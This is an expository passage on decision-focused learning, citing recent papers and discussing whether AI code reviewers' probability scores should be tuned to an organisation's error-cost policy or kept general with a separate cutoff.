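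Retraining can take a lot of computation. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) lists routing, inventory control and healthcare operations among the fields where predictions feed into an optimisation problem. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that many training methods have to solve that problem every time they evaluate a prediction. Its method avoids this by calculating alternative solutions in advance. When the decision is whether to approve or reject a patch, the optimisation is a single comparison, so the main drawbacks are having to retrain the model and losing a score that others can reuse.

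*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) studies models that update repeatedly as conditions change. In its simulations, these models outperformed ones trained only for accurate predictions. The changing costs there are facts about the world that the model has to predict, not an organisation's views about which errors matter most. Using the same approach for a changing policy might improve decisions, but the scores from different periods would no longer be comparable.

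Decision-focused learning also can't justify the changes in the code reviewers' estimates. A score tuned to the 10:1 policy should lead to smaller losses under that policy, but the estimates from the 10:1 prompt led to larger losses than those from the equal-cost prompt when the researchers applied the 10:1 rule to both. A company that wants the benefits of tuning can store a general probability and fit a separate cutoff or correction for its current costs. When those costs change, it needs to replace only the cutoff or correction.
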